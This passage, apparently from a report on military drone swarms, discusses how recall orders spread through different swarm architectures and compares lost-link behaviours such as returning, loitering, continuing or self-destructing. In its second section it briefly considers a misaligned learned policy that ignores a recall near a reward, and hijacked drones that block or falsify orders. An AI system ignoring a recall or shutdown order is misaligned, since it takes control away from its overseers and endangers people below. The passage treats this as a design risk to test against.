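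How far a recall spreads depends on the swarm's architecture. A leader can pass it to every follower quickly, but a hijacked leader can withhold it, so the followers should also listen for the commander directly. In a consensus swarm, members should relay the signed message and check its signature instead of counting how many neighbours have turned back. As with accusations in the blocklist protocol, a connectivity of F+1 would be enough to get the recall past F members that refuse to relay it. A stigmergic swarm that shares a digital map can carry the recall as a map entry, but a robot that reads marks on the ground won't receive the recall until it comes across a mark carrying it. In a flock, a few drones that hear the recall and turn for home might draw some of the others with them.

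A hijacked drone may ignore a recall order. A spoofed drone will obey it but may fly to the wrong place. A misaligned drone should also obey if a separate, simple controller handles the order. If the order is instead just another input to a learned policy, the designers have to test that the policy obeys it, including when the drone is close to a reward.

Even a pause can cause problems, because fixed-wing aircraft can't stop as ground robots can, and fifty aircraft that start circling at the same moment need room. The order should therefore handle weapons and movement separately, with the swarm holding fire immediately and then gathering or turning back using a rehearsed maneuver.

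### What the vehicles do when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour matters most when everything else has failed, and an enemy can trigger it with a jammer. Swarms also need it in routine operations. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that military communications can drop out without any attack, and that under water there may be no link for much of a mission. A swarm that abandoned its mission at every interruption would be useless there.

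| Behaviour | What it relies on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A correct position, enough fuel and a clear route | Spoofed drones go to the wrong place, and many vehicles arrive together |
| Land or stop | Safe ground nearby | People below, or capture of the vehicle and its keys |
| Loiter | Fuel and room to circle | It only postpones the choice, and the vehicles are exposed while they wait |
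| Continue | Limits and target information that are still right | The swarm attacks on orders that nobody can correct |
| Self-destruct | A reliable mechanism | Falling debris, and an enemy can destroy the swarm by jamming it |

Returning to base requires working software and navigation at a time when something has already gone wrong. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, a Fire Scout, lost its link on a test flight from Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its stored plan to return, and it flew 37 kilometres and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. In a swarm of twenty drones running the same software, every drone might have done the same.

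Letting a swarm continue after it loses contact with its commander preserves the mission and gives the enemy the least reason to jam. This is reasonable for an unarmed search, and perhaps for an attack on a fixed target that a person has already approved. It is the most dangerous option for a swarm that picks its own targets, as the jammed Russian drones that struck scattered buildings in Kyiv suggest.

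The Danish company Nordic Wing's Raptor attack drone destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio link for a prolonged period, cannot find its target, runs low on power or suffers a critical failure, a company representative told Nordic Defence Sector. This rules out a long unsupervised flight and keeps the drone out of enemy hands. The approach suits a cheap, single-use drone over a battlefield. Over a town, the debris could hurt people. An army that relied on such drones could also lose many of them to one jammer.

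A sequence of steps is often better than a single rule. An armed swarm could lock its weapons as soon as its permission expires, circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, and then fly home by on-board navigation. Locking the weapons first makes a mistake in the later steps less likely to kill anyone. The drawback is that jamming could take away support that soldiers were counting on, so they would need to know about this risk in advance.

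Unlike a single drone, a swarm can lose its link to the commander in part, so its members may disagree about whether the link is lost. Jamming may cut off half of them while the rest still hear the commander. If each drone judges for itself, the swarm splits, and some members go home while others attack with fewer drones than planned. If the members relay messages to one another, the swarm can stay together, but a hijacked drone could tell the others that the commander wants them to continue. It is safer for the drones to accept only recent messages that the commander has signed, whichever member relays them.

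Leader-follower swarms need an extra rule, because a follower can lose contact with its leader, its commander or both. A follower that has lost only the leader can take a new one. A leader that has lost the commander should alert its followers, but an attacker who has hijacked the leader would want to block that alert, so each follower should keep its own timer. Members of a stigmergic swarm also need timers, because the marks will keep prompting them to act long after the last person has lost contact.

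These choices depend on the mission, so a manufacturer cannot make them well for every case. The same drones might be set to continue over open sea, return from a crowded border, and land during an exercise at home. A commander who launches them without knowing how they are set leaves the decision to whoever last configured them.
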